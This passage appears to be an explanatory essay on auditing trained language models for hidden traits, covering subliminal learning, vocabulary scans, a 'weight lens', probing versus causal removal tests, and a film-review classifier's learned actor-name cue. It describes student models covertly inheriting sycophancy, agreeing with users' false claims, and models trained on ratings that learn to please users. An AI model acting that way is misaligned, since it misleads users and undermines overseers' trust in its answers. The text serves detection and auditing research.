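The researchers who traced these shortcuts had planted them, so they knew what to look for. An auditor may not know, as when a teacher model passed on a preference for owls to a student model through number sequences. Two recent methods are meant to identify a hidden trait by examining the trained student, without access to its teacher or training data.

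Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models a strong tendency to produce one word, such as "seven". Student models learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every word except that one, but still picked up the tendency. This happened because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words such as "eight" and "nine", and a model's internal representations of these words overlap. In one student, the probability of the omitted word rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

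Madl then compared each student's probabilities for its whole vocabulary with those of students that had no hidden trait, to find words that had become unusually probable. The omitted word was among the top five for all 32 students in each of two model families. In a larger series of tests, it was in the top five 80% of the time, and all the misses involved the same word. The scan works because the trait is itself a raised probability, so it shows up in what the student produces even though leaving the word out of training hides it from anyone who checks only the training targets.

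*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a "weight lens", which doesn't require running the student at all. It starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights, ΔW, and measures how much of this change points in the direction that represents each word in the original model:

score(word) = Σ ‖τ · ΔW‖²

Here τ is the word's direction, and the sum runs over the parts of the network that write to its main stream of activations. If a change wrote only the pair (3, 1), and the directions for "owl" and "cat" were (1, 0) and (0, 1), "owl" would score 9 and "cat" would score 1.

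The researchers tried this on 30 students trained on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal or colour. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. The near misses were related words, such as "kitten" for students of a cat-loving teacher. Looking at the weights worked better than looking at the answers. When the researchers ranked 30 possible favourites by how much training had raised the probability of each, the right one came first for only 5 of the 30 students.

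The lens's results have to be compared with its results for students that have no trait, because it ranks some word first for every model. It also did much worse when teachers hated the animal or colour. For 19 students of such teachers, the trait was never in the top ten, and its median rank was 1,033. The highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful". The researchers then removed the direction of the top word and ranked the others again, repeating this up to 20 times, which revealed the trait for 10 of the 19.

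Conditional behaviour is even harder to name. Madl trained students to copy a sycophantic teacher, which agreed with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The training left out words that directly express agreement or correction, yet the students acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan detected something unusual in such a student, but no single word means "agree with false claims", and suppressing the words it flagged did not change the behaviour. On the same model, the scan ranked a hidden single-word trait first.

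Someone who suspected sycophancy could have found it with a few questions. Madl measured it by subtracting the rise in agreement with true claims from the rise in agreement with false ones. A student that became 30 points more likely to agree with both would score zero, because it had merely become more agreeable. A student whose agreement rose 30 points for false claims and 5 for true ones would score 25. This is another cue-conflict test, because it separates what the user said from what is true. Madl's models were small and the test used only about 20 facts, so better scans may still succeed where this one failed.

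### Readable but unused

Even when a method finds something in the weights, it may not match what the model does. A version of the weight lens ranked "disgusting" first for every student of a teacher that hated its trait. But the three students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Two of them almost never named a cat when asked which animal they hate.

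Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from the network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information that no later step uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. For example, a network could copy two inputs into two hidden units, then multiply the first unit by 1 and the second by 0 to produce its output. A probe could recover the second input perfectly from the hidden units, even though that input has no effect on the output.

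A better test is to remove the information and see whether the model behaves differently. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 using amnesic probing. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a probe can read a property is not correlated with how important the property is to the model's task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that classified statements as true or false. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model reversed 13% to 27% of its answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

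Removal can also make a cue look less important than it is. Suppose two hidden units both output +1 when a cue is present and −1 when it is absent, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is positive. Removing either unit alone changes no answers, although the network depends entirely on the cue. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also argues that removing a single direction from a model's activations does not test whether the model needs it. Researchers can also add a direction to steer the model, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable and then steering with it is a stricter test than doing either alone.

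Biologists need a similar distinction. Tooby and Cosmides claim only that adaptations record the past, because many other traits are by-products, such as the sound of a heartbeat. They recognise an adaptation by parts that fit the problem it solves too well for chance to be a likely explanation. A camera trace that a probe can read halfway through an image network may also be just a by-product, and only a change in the network's answers would show otherwise.

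### The film reviews, step by step

The film-review classifier can show how to combine a log with these tests. The first step is to use the log to find cues the model could have learned. Someone with all 24,862 training reviews can count how often each name appears with each label. If a name appears in 25 reviews and all are negative, it stands out, because the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 33 million. If 20 of the 25 are negative, the link is much harder to notice. The probability of at least 20 is about 1 in 500, so in a larger collection with 5,000 such names, about ten would look at least this negative by chance.

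A network can learn a coincidence as well as any other pattern in its training data, so all of those names are candidates. Eshuijs and colleagues found that even a link of this strength lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on reviews with the opposite label, when each inserted name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time. But the counts don't show which candidates the network learned. They also leave out any property that nobody thought to count and any trait that readers can't find in the data.

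The next step is to separate the candidates by changing one at a time. Eshuijs and colleagues changed only the actor's name in the same reviews, keeping the gender the same so that the sentences still made sense. In models that had seen the inserted names in 0.3% of their training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the bad actor's. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% with the original name to 33% with the good actor's. Since only the names had changed, they must have caused the difference.

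Such a test covers only the cues it varies. If swapping the name in 300 randomly chosen reviews changed no answers, we could be 95% confident that such swaps change fewer than 1% of answers, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. But the model might still be using the length of the review, which more name swaps would not reveal.

The test also doesn't show where the model learned the cue. GPT-2 had already trained on a lot of web text, so it might have learned to associate an actor with bad films before it saw any of these reviews. To find out, an engineer can repeat the fine-tuning from the same starting parameters, with the same reviews in the same order, but with random names in place of the suspicious one. If the effect disappears, the link in the reviews caused it. Eshuijs and colleagues ran a similar test by varying how often the names appeared. When 1% of the training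 reviews contained an inserted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name conflicted with the correct label, and the effect was smaller when the names were rarer.

Retraining can miss a cause if the data contain a substitute. If the bad actor always worked with the same director, a model that never saw the actor's name could learn to use the director's instead. Similarly, models kept many facts after researchers had filtered out the sentences that stated them. Retraining a large model from scratch is also very expensive, so developers may have to use a smaller one, which might rely on a different cue. Developers must also identify a regularity before they can alter it in the data.

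The most serious gap at every step is therefore that someone has to suspect a cue before they can count, vary or remove it. Scans of the finished model can turn up candidate cues that nobody had thought of, but so far they work best when the trait is a single word.

If all three steps agree, we can say that this model marks down reviews that mention a certain actor, and that it does so because of particular reviews in its training data. A claim about a model's goals is much broader, because it also covers situations unlike any the model has encountered. Suppose developers reward a model for answers that users rate as helpful, and someone concludes from the log that the model aims to help. It might instead have learned to please users, which would have earned nearly the same rewards. A cue-conflict test could ask for an opinion on a bad business plan that the user obviously loves. If the model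 repeatedly praises the plan, we have reason to doubt that it simply aims to help. If it points out the flaws, that counts against the idea that it aims only to please, at least in conversations of this kind. It might still have some other goal that neither the developers nor the testers have ever separated from helping.
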